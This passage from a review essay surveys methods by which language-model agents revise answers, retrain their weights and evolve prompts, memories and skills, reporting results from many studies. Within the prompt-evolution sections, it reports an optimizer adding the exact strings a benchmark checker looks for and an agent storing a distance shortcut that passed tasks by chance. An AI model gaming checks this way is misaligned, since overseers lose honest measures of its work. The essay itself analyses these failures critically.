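The theoretical argument against unaided revision is that a model gains no new information about the right answer by rereading its own. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) states this in terms of information theory and predicts that such revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer. But on many problems, the model already has all the information it needs and has not yet worked out the answer. A second pass may help there because it adds computation, and checking a proposed answer can be much easier than finding one.

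In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models on such a problem, Boolean satisfiability, which involves finding true/false values that make a logical formula true. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% when it revised its answers without tools or feedback. It repaired about three quarters of its wrong answers and spoiled none of the right ones, which is close to the ideal case of b = 0. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

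Revision helped less, or not at all, where answers were harder to check. On a multiple-choice set of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Across the reasoning subtasks, the gain from revision correlated with two other language models' ratings of how checkable each one was (ρ = 0.65). These results refute the blanket claim that models can't correct themselves unaided. However, Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with an equal number of independent attempts, so Huang and colleagues' objection about compute still stands.

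Tao and colleagues found that revision brought little or no benefit on their tasks, even for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its accuracy on multiple-choice maths rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. Revision increased all five main models' error by 5% to 29% when they guessed the rating that accompanied a film review. Human annotators improved on both tasks under the same conditions. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

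In Zhang's data, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. Zhang also tried a "gate", a small classifier that decides from the first answer whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the records do not fully establish that the test data were independent.

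Reasoning models may also gain less from a separate revision step because they already check and correct themselves while producing the first answer. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason for Gemini's smaller gains. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer reasoning during self-correction tended to go with lower accuracy in small models, including reasoning models.

### What has replaced the 2023 loops

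According to Chen and colleagues, almost every new system in their survey bases its criticism on an outside signal, and papers on purely intrinsic correction have become rare. These systems still generate, criticise and revise answers, but the criticism now comes from something that can detect an error. For example, a system that writes database queries runs them and reads the result, and a planning system passes its plan to a logical validator that returns the step where the plan fails.

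Other work makes the criticism more structured. *CyberCorrect* (2026) treats correction as a feedback control system. A detector estimates an error's type, severity and location, and a controller writes a repair prompt for that type. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) has the model build an abstract description of the task to guide its revisions. A small model can also use a larger model's description.

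A third approach trains models to correct themselves. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works with reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning, and that prompting alone had succeeded only on unusually suitable tasks. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes a resulting shift toward training on mistakes. This training updates the model's weights, but the corrections it teaches take place within a single task.

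### Feedback, computation and a stopping rule

Answer revision needs feedback that separates right answers from wrong ones better than the first attempt did, not just more text. Another model's solutions can help a weak solver but mislead a strong one. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions from Mistral on 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the roles were reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

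Revising an answer also takes extra computation. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, one round of revision took three model calls instead of one, and two rounds took five. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, class this kind of method as "test-time scaling", which improves an output by using more computation on it. A gate like Zhang's can save some of that computation because it is applied before the second answer is generated, unlike a rule that compares two finished answers.

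Finally, the loop needs a stopping rule. The agent can stop when a test passes, when it runs out of budget or when its drafts no longer change. Unchanging drafts can mean that the answer is finished or that the model is stuck, so DeVilling proposes using them as a cue to seek an outside check. The agent also needs a rule for choosing which draft to submit. Self-Refine returns the last one by default, but an agent with a reliable checker can keep the best draft so far, so that a bad revision wastes time but doesn't make the submitted answer worse.

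### Checking one answer

Improvement is easier to verify here than at any other level. If the bug-fixing agent revises a patch, one can compare the first and last versions by running the same tests on both. A change to its weights or standing instructions could affect every later task, so testing it requires a sample of tasks. A bad revision can still do damage if someone merges the patch, but the error does not carry over to the agent's later tasks.

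This advantage depends on having a checker. If a project has no tests for the reported bug, the agent can write its own, but the patch and the tests may then share the same misunderstanding. The false passes on MBPP show how a loop can stop on a wrong answer. Other tasks may have nothing to run. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation with nine models in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. A reader who doesn't know the source language could tell that the text had become smoother, but not whether it had become more faithful.

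Without a checker, one cannot tell whether revision repaired or spoiled a particular answer, and can only estimate b and c from similar tasks with known answers. Reitich found that such estimates predicted accuracy well on new problems from the same source, but could fail when the mix of problem types changed. If an agent gets most tasks of a given kind right, the formula implies that it should keep its first answer unless there is good evidence that b is very small.

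## Updating the model's weights from experience

A weight update, unlike answer revision, carries experience over to later tasks. The agent attempts many tasks, an evaluator filters or scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model then makes the next batch of attempts.

The training step is usually either filtered fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Filtered fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce only the accepted attempts. Reinforcement learning assigns every attempt a numerical reward and makes high-reward attempts more probable and low-reward ones less probable. Filtered fine-tuning is roughly the special case of reinforcement learning in which accepted attempts get a reward of 1 and rejected attempts get 0.

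### STaR: training on successful reasoning

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for language models. The researchers had thousands of questions with correct answers but only about ten worked solutions, which they put in the prompt as examples. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers kept the reasoning whenever the final answer was correct, trained the model on it, and repeated the process until scores stopped rising.

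In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so it eventually stops improving. STaR therefore gives the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. The training example omits the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this step "rationalization".

The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% when trained to give answers without reasoning. It scored 68.8% after STaR without rationalization and 72.5% with it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.7%. The final maths model trained on only 28.7% of the available problems because the model had found no correct solution to the rest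 during the STaR process.

The filter checks the answer but not the reasoning. With five options, a model can guess correctly 20% of the time, and some of the reasoning that passed only asserted that the chosen option fitted the question. Sampling more varied attempts produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and models trained on them did worse. The model also needs some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic.

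V-STaR, which *RL-STaR* (2024) lists among STaR's successors, also uses the wrong solutions, to train a verifier. STaR retrains the original model on the newest data each round, while other methods continue training the previous round's model. *AdaSTaR* (2025) calls these approaches "resetting" and "accumulating". Resetting prevents the weight changes from a bad round from carrying over directly, although the latest model still generates the next training set.

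### What a faulty filter lets through

Suppose that a fraction a of the model's attempts is right. The filter accepts a fraction f of the wrong attempts and rejects a fraction m of the right ones. The share of wrong examples in the training set is then

w = (1 − a)f / [(1 − a)f + a(1 − m)]

Take 1,000 patches from a bug-fixing agent that is right 30% of the time, and a test suite that accepts 10% of wrong patches and rejects 10% of right ones. The suite accepts 70 of the 700 wrong patches and 270 of the 300 right ones, so 21% of the training examples are wrong. The same suite gives very different results for agents of different ability:

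| Right attempts (a) | Wrong patches accepted | Right patches accepted | Wrong share of training set (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 720 | 3% |
| 30% | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 5% | 95 | 45 | 68% |

A filter that seems reliable on easy bugs can therefore accept mostly wrong examples on hard ones, which are the bugs an agent most needs to learn from. The rate of wrong acceptances (f) also matters more than the rate of wrong rejections (m). At 30% accuracy, reducing f from 10% to 1% lowers the share of accepted examples that are wrong from 21% to under 3%, while reducing m to zero lowers it only to 19%.

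A filter is useful only if it accepts right attempts at a higher rate than wrong ones (1 − m > f). The training set then has a larger share of right attempts than the model's unfiltered output. If the two rates are equal, the filter leaves that share unchanged, and training on the remaining examples is no better than training on a random sample.

A model trained on filtered examples can still be worse than the model that generated them. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on arithmetic, measuring selection quality on a scale from 0.5 (random selection) to 1 (a perfect verifier). Without verification, a model trained on 10 million generated examples did worse than the generator, even though the generator's original training set was 50 times smaller. The trained model did better than the generator once selection quality reached about 0.6, so an imperfect verifier was enough in this experiment.

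### SEAL: the model writes its own training data

STaR trains the model on its own attempts. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, in which the model writes material specifically for training itself. It reads a new passage or task and produces a "self-edit", which contains training data and may also specify settings such as the learning rate.

SEAL has two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on one self-edit and tests the result. The outer loop rewards self-edits that improved the copy and trains the original model to write more like them. Zweiger and colleagues tried standard reinforcement learning algorithms for the outer loop but found them unstable, so they sampled several self-edits and fine-tuned the model on the successful ones, much as STaR does with reasoning.

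In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to absorb facts from a passage and then answer questions without seeing it. The self-edit was a list of the passage's implications. Mean accuracy was as follows:

| Training material | Accuracy without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| Passage and the model's implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
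| Passage and the model's implications, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% |

The outer loop added 7.3 points and made the small model's training notes about as useful for training it as notes written by a much stronger model. When the model trained on 200 passages together, SEAL scored 43.8%, compared with 41.0% without the outer loop.

The second experiment used visual puzzles from ARC, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose how to transform the examples into more training data and which training settings to use. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. The test was very small, with eight puzzles and five self-edits for each, and Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right training settings. A configuration designed by people reached 100%.

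SEAL comes close to letting the model change its own update procedure, because the model's output determines part of how it trains. However, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the self-edits cover only data and training settings, while a fixed operator updates the weights. The model also cannot change the outer loop or its reward.

### RetroAgent: rewarding partial progress

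STaR and SEAL use outcomes to select what the model trains on, but an agent may fail a long task hundreds of times before it succeeds once. If all these failures earn zero reward, a near miss gives the same training signal as an aimless attempt. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for partial progress, which the agent estimates itself.

After each attempt, the model reads the record and writes a progress score φ between 0 and 1, a prediction of whether the attempt succeeded, and a lesson. The extra reward is

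R = max(0, φ − Φ)

where Φ is the highest average success rate that any earlier batch of attempts reached on the same task. For example, if the best batch of attempts at a shopping task succeeded 25% of the time, an attempt that finds the right product but buys the wrong colour might score 0.6 and earn 0.35. As the agent gets better at the task, Φ rises and the same partial success earns less. This reward is added to the environment's own reward for completing the task.

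RetroAgent stores the lessons in a memory, so it combines a weight update with a scaffold change. Only half of the training attempts use retrieved lessons, which keeps the agent exploring on its own. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. One version of RetroAgent only prompts the model to reflect, while the other also rewards it during training for correctly predicting success.

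These are success rates for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three runs. GiGPO is an earlier method that assigns credit to individual steps more precisely than GRPO does.

| Method | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Shopping (WebShop) | Box puzzles (Sokoban) | MineSweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.3% | 66.9% | 11.2% | 39.3% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| RetroAgent, prompted reflection | 91.7% | 78.9% | 32.6% | 47.9% |
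| RetroAgent, trained reflection | 95.6% | 82.3% | 38.3% | 48.2% |

Part of this gain comes from RetroAgent's use of discounted returns, a different way of adding up the reward over an attempt's steps, rather than from reflection. Ordinary GRPO rose from 66.9% to 74.7% on WebShop when it also used discounted returns, which accounts for about half of RetroAgent's 15.4-point lead. Most of the improvement does seem to be in the weights, since RetroAgent still scored 77.1% on WebShop with its memory switched off at test time.

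With prompted reflection, the model's reflections became steadily less accurate as the agent improved, even though the prompt included the outcome of each attempt. Trained reflection stayed accurate. An evaluator that works for the first version of an agent may therefore work less well for later versions. Even in the trained version, the reflection reward checks only the prediction of success, not the progress score, so training could favour failed attempts that look promising. The environment's reward limits this problem because the agent still earns it for actual success.

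### Code models that train on what they approve

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) removed that outside reward in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*. They ran four code models through five rounds of generating programs, selecting 5,000 and training on them. Some runs used no filter. Others used an external filter, which either checked that the code compiled or applied fixed rules on length and repetition. In the remaining runs, the model filtered its own code, either by how predictable the code was to the model or by how strongly it favoured the label "good" over "bad". These self-filters kept the top quarter of candidates.

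With the good/bad filter, the model's acceptance scores rose while the correctness of its code on outside benchmarks fell. An observer who saw only the scores would have concluded that the model was improving. Every filter Song and colleagues tested left every model below its starting score. The results on HumanEval+, a set of Python problems with extensive tests, were:

| Model | Before training | No filter | External filter | Self-filter |
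|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

The last two columns show the better filter of each kind for that model. Song and colleagues use a theorem to explain why self-filtering failed. If the model accepts everything it is likely to write with the same probability, the accepted code has the same distribution as the unfiltered code, so training proceeds as if there were no filter. This is the case 1 − m = f in the formula above. The theorem doesn't describe the experiment exactly, because a filter that always discards three quarters of the candidates still selects for something, but the filter had stopped selecting for code that works. In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, 32.0% of the self-approved programs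 ran successfully, compared with 33.4% in the unfiltered run.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external verification, but their results are better evidence against self-review than for external verification. The self-filter beat the external filter on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, and the external filters did not prevent the decline. The compile check raised the share of accepted programs that ran to 89.8%, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. None of the main filters tested whether a program solved its problem, which would be the equivalent of STaR's check for correct answers. The runs also continued training from the previous round's model, unlike STaR, and the additional comparison runs used a single random seed. The experiment therefore shows that compiling is too weak a criterion, but not how well a good test suite would have worked.

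### Collapse, and gains that hide losses

The decline in Song and colleagues' models is a form of what researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), whose work Song and colleagues summarise, showed that models trained repeatedly on generated data first drift away from the original distribution and later lose rare events. Sampling alone can cause this loss. If a model uses an unusual but valid repair in one of every 1,000 programs on average, a sample of 1,000 programs has a 37% chance of omitting it. A successor trained only on that sample is unlikely to produce the repair, and later rounds are unlikely to bring it back.

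A model trained on its own output can become more accurate while its output loses variety. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), models generated logical expressions and trained on them for up to 50 generations. The share of correct expressions increased, but this measure could not detect a loss of variety, because a model that wrote the same correct expression every time would get a perfect score.

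Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, found a similar pattern in models that trained on their own solutions to reasoning problems. The models improved on benchmarks, but their outputs became less diverse and they did worse on problems unlike those in training. Wu and colleagues call this "self-improvement reversal". They mainly criticise pass@1, the usual measure, which records how often a single attempt succeeds. A bug-fixing agent could raise its pass@1 by producing its most common type of repair more consistently, while losing the less common repairs that hard bugs require.

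Later work has concentrated on two remedies, verification and fresh data. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), researchers have found in experiments that training on a verified subset of generated data can produce a much better model than training on unverified data, and sometimes a better one than training on the full human-written dataset. For fresh data, Song and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Suresh and colleagues that keeping any fixed fraction of real data in each generation limits how far the model can drift.

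A limit on drift can still allow a large loss in performance. When Song and colleagues made 5% of the training set fresh, verified data, the final model kept only 18% of its original score, compared with 25% when they used the same filter without fresh data. This single experiment doesn't show that fresh data does harm, but 5% was clearly not enough to prevent the decline. Filtering may not be enough over many rounds either. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that when every round used the same amount of generated data, models first improved and then deteriorated, even though a reward model filtered the data. Increasing the amount each round gave steadier gains, although some of those runs also declined after very long training.

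### Weights, computation, reward and retention

Retraining a model requires access to its weights. An agent that only sends text to a company's hosted model can revise answers and edit its scaffold, but it can't retrain the model unless the company offers that service. Partly for this reason, the published experiments described here used small open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues caution that outsiders can see self-improvement inside frontier laboratories only through what the laboratories publish, so readers may learn little from these results about the most advanced systems.

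Training also takes much longer than revising an answer. To score a single self-edit, SEAL fine-tunes and tests a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of its passage experiment involved 250 self-edits, which would take two to three hours if run one after another. RetroAgent took longer to train than GRPO overall, but it reached GRPO's best WebShop score in 32% to 46% less time.

The reward signal is often the hardest requirement to meet. STaR needs correct answers, SEAL needs reference questions for each passage, and RetroAgent needs an environment that reports success. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context. This would extend SEAL to material without reference questions, but it would also make the method more like those in which models reward themselves. The same misunderstanding could then enter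 both the training data and the test.

Finally, the model has to retain what it already knew. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. SEAL had no protection against it. Possible protections include penalising worse performance on old tasks and restricting updates so that they interfere less with existing knowledge. RetroAgent's training penalises moving too far from a reference model, which limits how much behaviour can change but does not target harmful changes specifically.

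### Checking a change that no one can read

No one can read a weight update as a list of edits, so the only practical check is to observe the new model's behaviour, which may have changed on any task.

An acceptance test can miss damage to the model's other knowledge. SEAL, for example, scores a self-edit by how well the updated model answers questions about one passage, so an edit that teaches this passage but damages the model's memory of ten others can still earn the full reward. Zweiger and colleagues found the forgetting only because they tested the model again on earlier passages.

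Some side effects of training don't appear in accuracy scores. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training often makes calibration much worse, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right. A bug-fixing agent might then repair more bugs but also submit its failed fixes with more confidence and ask for help less often when it needs it. Training may also weaken safety behaviour that the task scores do not measure.

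A useful comparison of the models before and after an update runs both on the same tasks, including kinds of task that were not in the training data, and counts gains and losses separately. If the new model fixes 20 bugs that the old one could not, but fails on 15 that the old one fixed, the net gain of five hides a substantial change in what the agent can do. Each model needs several attempts per bug, because a single attempt may succeed by luck and cannot show whether the model's solutions have become less varied. The comparison still covers only the tasks that someone thought to include. The bug report and the project's existing tests suggest what to check in a patch, but there is no comparable list for a general-purpose model.

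## Changing prompts, memory and skills

An agent with frozen weights may still act differently if its scaffold saves a sentence after one task and adds it to the model's input on a later one. The result depends on the sentence's content and on when the scaffold loads it.

### One lesson, from failure to reuse

Suppose the bug-fixing agent has to repair a parser. It edits the file that contains the fault, but the project's build regenerates that file from a grammar definition, overwriting the edit, so the tests still fail. Afterwards, a model call receives the log and the test result, with an instruction to extract anything reusable. The model writes: "The build generates this project's parser file. Edit the grammar instead, then rebuild." The scaffold stores this text with an identifier.

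Weeks later, a bug report mentions a parsing error. The scaffold turns the report and the stored entries into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. It adds the closest entries to the model's input, and the agent opens the grammar first.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The extraction step might identify the wrong cause and produce a lesson about stricter error handling. Retrieval might miss the lesson, or return it for another project whose developers wrote the parser by hand. The model might also ignore the lesson.

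*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluates two methods for learning from past attempts. Agent Workflow Memory extracts step-by-step workflows from successful attempts only and loads all of them for every task. ReasoningBank extracts more general lessons from both successes and failures and retrieves only the most relevant ones.

### Prompt, memory entry or skill

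A lesson in the standing prompt is included in every task, so the agent can't fail to retrieve it, but a lesson about one project is then also included in work on all the others. GEPA is a method that rewrites the system prompt after a model has analysed logs of earlier attempts. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), its prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195 over two phases of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The new lines included lessons for five named benchmark tasks, which are unlikely to help with any other task. Some of these lessons gave the exact output strings that the benchmark's checker looks for.

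A memory entry is usually shorter than a prompt and reaches the model only when the scaffold retrieves it. A skill is a packaged procedure. According to *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), it typically has a name, a note on when to use it, a body of instructions, supporting files such as templates or scripts, and checks for deciding when the work is done. Adding a skill that includes a script is partly a code-level change. One sample instruction is to run the full test suite and fix all failures. That is sensible in a project whose tests normally pass, but in one with old, unrelated failures it could lead the agent to rewrite code nobody asked it to touch.

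The form in which an agent keeps its experience matters less than whether the content is still true. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tasks that they completed only 3–10% of the time without experience from an earlier task. The experience took four forms: the original conversation, a memory file, retrieved entries from that file, and a reusable script with a note. In all four forms, valid experience made the tasks possible, but much of that gain disappeared when the experience was out of date.

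### ACE: editing a playbook one bullet at a time

Having a model rewrite all the stored text after each task, the obvious way to maintain it, can make an agent less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a test of an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email by writing code. By step 60 the stored text had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or word fragments), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the text to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no stored text.

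Their own method, ACE, avoids full rewrites. It keeps a "playbook" of separate bullets. Each bullet has an identifier, a small piece of content such as a strategy or a common mistake, and counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. One round works as follows:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its input and flags the bullets that helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector goes through the record of the attempt, with any feedback, and extracts lessons.
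3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new or revised bullets.
4. Ordinary code merges these into the playbook. It appends new bullets, updates existing ones in place and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings.

The first three roles use the same model with different prompts. The parser lesson would become one new bullet, and existing bullets would keep their wording unless they duplicated the new one.

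These are AppWorld results for DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged over four completion scores. Each adaptive method learned from training tasks before the test.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.4% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 46.0% |
| GEPA | 46.4% |
| ACE, no Reflector, one pass through the training tasks | 55.1% |
| ACE, one pass | 56.8% |
| ACE, up to five passes | 59.4% |
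| ACE, up to five passes, without correct answers | 57.2% |

About three quarters of the gain remained without the Reflector or the repeated passes, so most of it seems to come from the itemised playbook. ACE also needed fewer attempts at training tasks than GEPA (357 versus 1,434).

ACE did only slightly worse on AppWorld without the correct answers because it could still use whether the agent's code ran as feedback. When feedback is poorer, ACE can lower accuracy. On FiNER, a task of sorting financial terms into 139 categories, a version of ACE that updated the playbook during the test raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% with the correct answers but lowered it to 67.3% without them. On a set of financial calculations, it raised accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the answers.

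### Whether the prompt optimizer can learn too

ACE changes the playbook, but the optimizer that writes the playbook doesn't get better with practice. Yusen Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), tested whether it could. Hu tried two variants that gave the optimizer a lasting state of its own, separate from the agent's playbook. One started with state built up by retrying tasks offline. The agent then attempted each task only once, as it might in a deployment where actions have permanent consequences.

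On AppWorld, neither variant reliably beat the corresponding ACE-style baseline. With a smaller model, the variant with lasting state produced a much larger playbook and did worse. Hu interprets this as a possible downside of letting prompts grow without curation. AppWorld's tasks are related and reuse the same interfaces, so the ordinary playbook may already capture most of what there is to learn. An optimizer that sees each task once also gets little evidence about which of its edits helped.

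Other results are more favourable, but not consistently. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) also added optimizer state to ACE. Two of its four AppWorld scores rose by about 5 points, and the other two fell by 1 to 2.5 points. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports gains over ACE from evolving the skill that writes the context. Evolving this skill is close to changing the update procedure. The method learns from repeated attempts at training tasks, so its gains don't contradict Hu's finding about tasks that come only once.

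Hu also ran ACE itself on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tools, and found no consistent improvement over agents that did not adapt. ACE's large gain on AppWorld may therefore depend on how much the tasks there have in common.

### Task order and luck

Ye and colleagues ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank three times each on three web-browsing benchmarks, using GPT-5-mini. Earlier papers had mostly reported a single run. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the agent's best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases (two methods, each tested on twelve groups of tasks). Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single figure. More variation is to be expected, because a lucky or unlucky early task changes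 the memory that all later tasks use.

ReasoningBank raised the average on WebArena from 54.8% to 56.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant over three runs (p = 0.23). Agent Workflow Memory lowered the average from 54.8% to 54.1%.

Even that small gain depended on the order of the tasks. WebArena's default order runs roughly from easy to hard. The agent without memory passed around 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those after about the 150th. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Users don't sort their requests by difficulty, so the shuffled result is a better guide to performance in deployment.

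The stored entries may explain this, since many recommended using an API, although the agent could only operate a browser. Others advised asking the user for confirmation, which the test environment did not support, so an agent could wait until its time ran out. On map tasks, the site sometimes failed to load and the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the Earth's surface. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, and the agent saved the method. Runs that saved it earlier retrieved it more often in later tasks.

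Ye and colleagues then gave the memory-writing model the scoring rules, error messages from the browser, and a prompt that ruled out unsupported actions. On one shuffled order, this raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the agent's 54.8% without memory.

### Retries and lasting updates

An agent can recover from a failure without learning anything it can use later. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery and learning separately, using long streams of tasks in which later tasks may depend on earlier ones. Each agent framework ran under three conditions. "Reset" wiped the workspace and the agent's state before every task, "Frozen" kept both but disabled learning updates, and "Evolving" kept both and allowed updates. The agent could submit each task up to three times, with feedback after a failure.

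Retries helped somewhat, but most successes came on the first submission. Of the runs that made a second submission, 24.8% eventually passed with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 27.6% with GLM-5.3.

The effect of lasting updates is much harder to see. These are DeepSeek V4 Flash's average scores on tasks that test working procedures, such as coding and data analysis:

| Framework | Frozen | Evolving | Saved learning state |
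|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 51.1 | 65.0 | No recorded change |
| Prime Agent | 52.6 | 67.4 | Changed often |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness | 55.4 | 56.6 | Changed often |
| OpenCode | 58.3 | 64.3 | No learner enabled |
| DeepSeek Harness | 72.9 | 80.6 | No learner enabled |

Three frameworks with no recorded learning scored 6 to 14 points higher under Evolving. Something other than learning must explain most or all of those differences, and it could also explain Prime Agent's 15 points. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the runs, and some runs used different versions of the software. They present the comparisons as descriptive.

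A small average gain can also hide a larger gain on some of the tasks. Adaptive Auto-Harness gained only 1.2 points over all 144 tasks but 13.3 on the 30 unseen tasks reserved for testing what it had learned. Showing that a saved lesson caused such a gain would require running the same tasks with and without the lesson.

### Gains, forgetting and outdated rules

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ten configurations on simulated trading tasks: an agent that kept nothing, one that kept its recent history, three memory methods and five methods that evolve skills. The model and tools stayed fixed. At six checkpoints, they copied the stored text and tested it on new episodes. They also tested the agents without access to that text.

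Most methods did better under familiar market conditions than under altered ones. Compared with the agent that stored nothing, the best method, SkillBoost, gained 1.60 points under familiar conditions and 0.54 under altered ones. SkillOpt gained 0.76 points under familiar conditions but lost 0.27 under altered ones. Turning off the stored skill lowered SkillBoost's score by 1.24 points but barely changed SkillOpt's, so only SkillBoost's gain clearly came from the skill it had stored.

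After learning three unrelated kinds of task, SkillOpt got worse at the original one in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than the agent that kept nothing (23.6%), but its average loss in those cases was larger, at 5.6 points compared with 3.1. When Lin and colleagues reversed a market relationship that the agents had learned, no method revised its rule reliably enough to pass a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons. Agents may find it easier to correct a rule when they have more than five learning episodes or a less noisy subject than markets, such as a software interface.

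The experiment also found a bottleneck in choosing which skill to save. Generating four candidate skills instead of one produced better candidates, but it widened the gap between the best candidate and the one the method saved. Stricter acceptance rules cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The stricter rules were safer mainly because they accepted fewer updates, since their validation scores agreed with results on unseen episodes only 56% of the time, no better than under the looser rules.

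### Contaminated skills and testing before use

Accepting fewer new skills can still be worthwhile. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write skills from its attempts at 50 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 and then try the same tasks again, for five rounds. One version loaded every new skill, while the other tested each skill before the agent could see it. With only three hand-written skills, the agent solved 46% of the tasks.

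| Round | Untested skills | Tasks solved | Tested skills | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

A new skill first had to pass a format check, a trial on 14 separate tasks to confirm that it did not lower the success rate, and a model's review for invented facts or contradictions. The scaffold then added the surviving skills to the prompt one at a time, keeping each only if the whole set did better with it. Dropping the trial lowered the final score from 72% to 62%. Dropping this selection step lowered it to 64%, although every extra skill had passed its individual checks, which is evidence that individually harmless skills can lower performance when combined.

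Shang and colleagues call the damage "contamination" because it spreads. The model writes new skills with the existing ones in its input, so flawed reasoning in one skill can carry over into later ones. Deleting eight harmful skills after round five recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since round three. Deleting all their descendants as well recovered 6.7. Shang and colleagues go too far in calling the loss irreversible, because an operator who had kept a copy of the round-three skills, and knew that round three was the peak, could restore them.

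These figures also need caution because the confidence intervals are about 30 points wide and the scores come from the same tasks that supplied the skills. On 25 new tasks, the tested skills raised the agent's score from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks. On 200 simpler command-line tasks, the agent still did better with the untested collection (65.5%) than with the hand-written skills (57.5%), and it did best with the tested skills (69.0%). The case for testing skills together is reasonable, but the rise and fall over five rounds needs replication.

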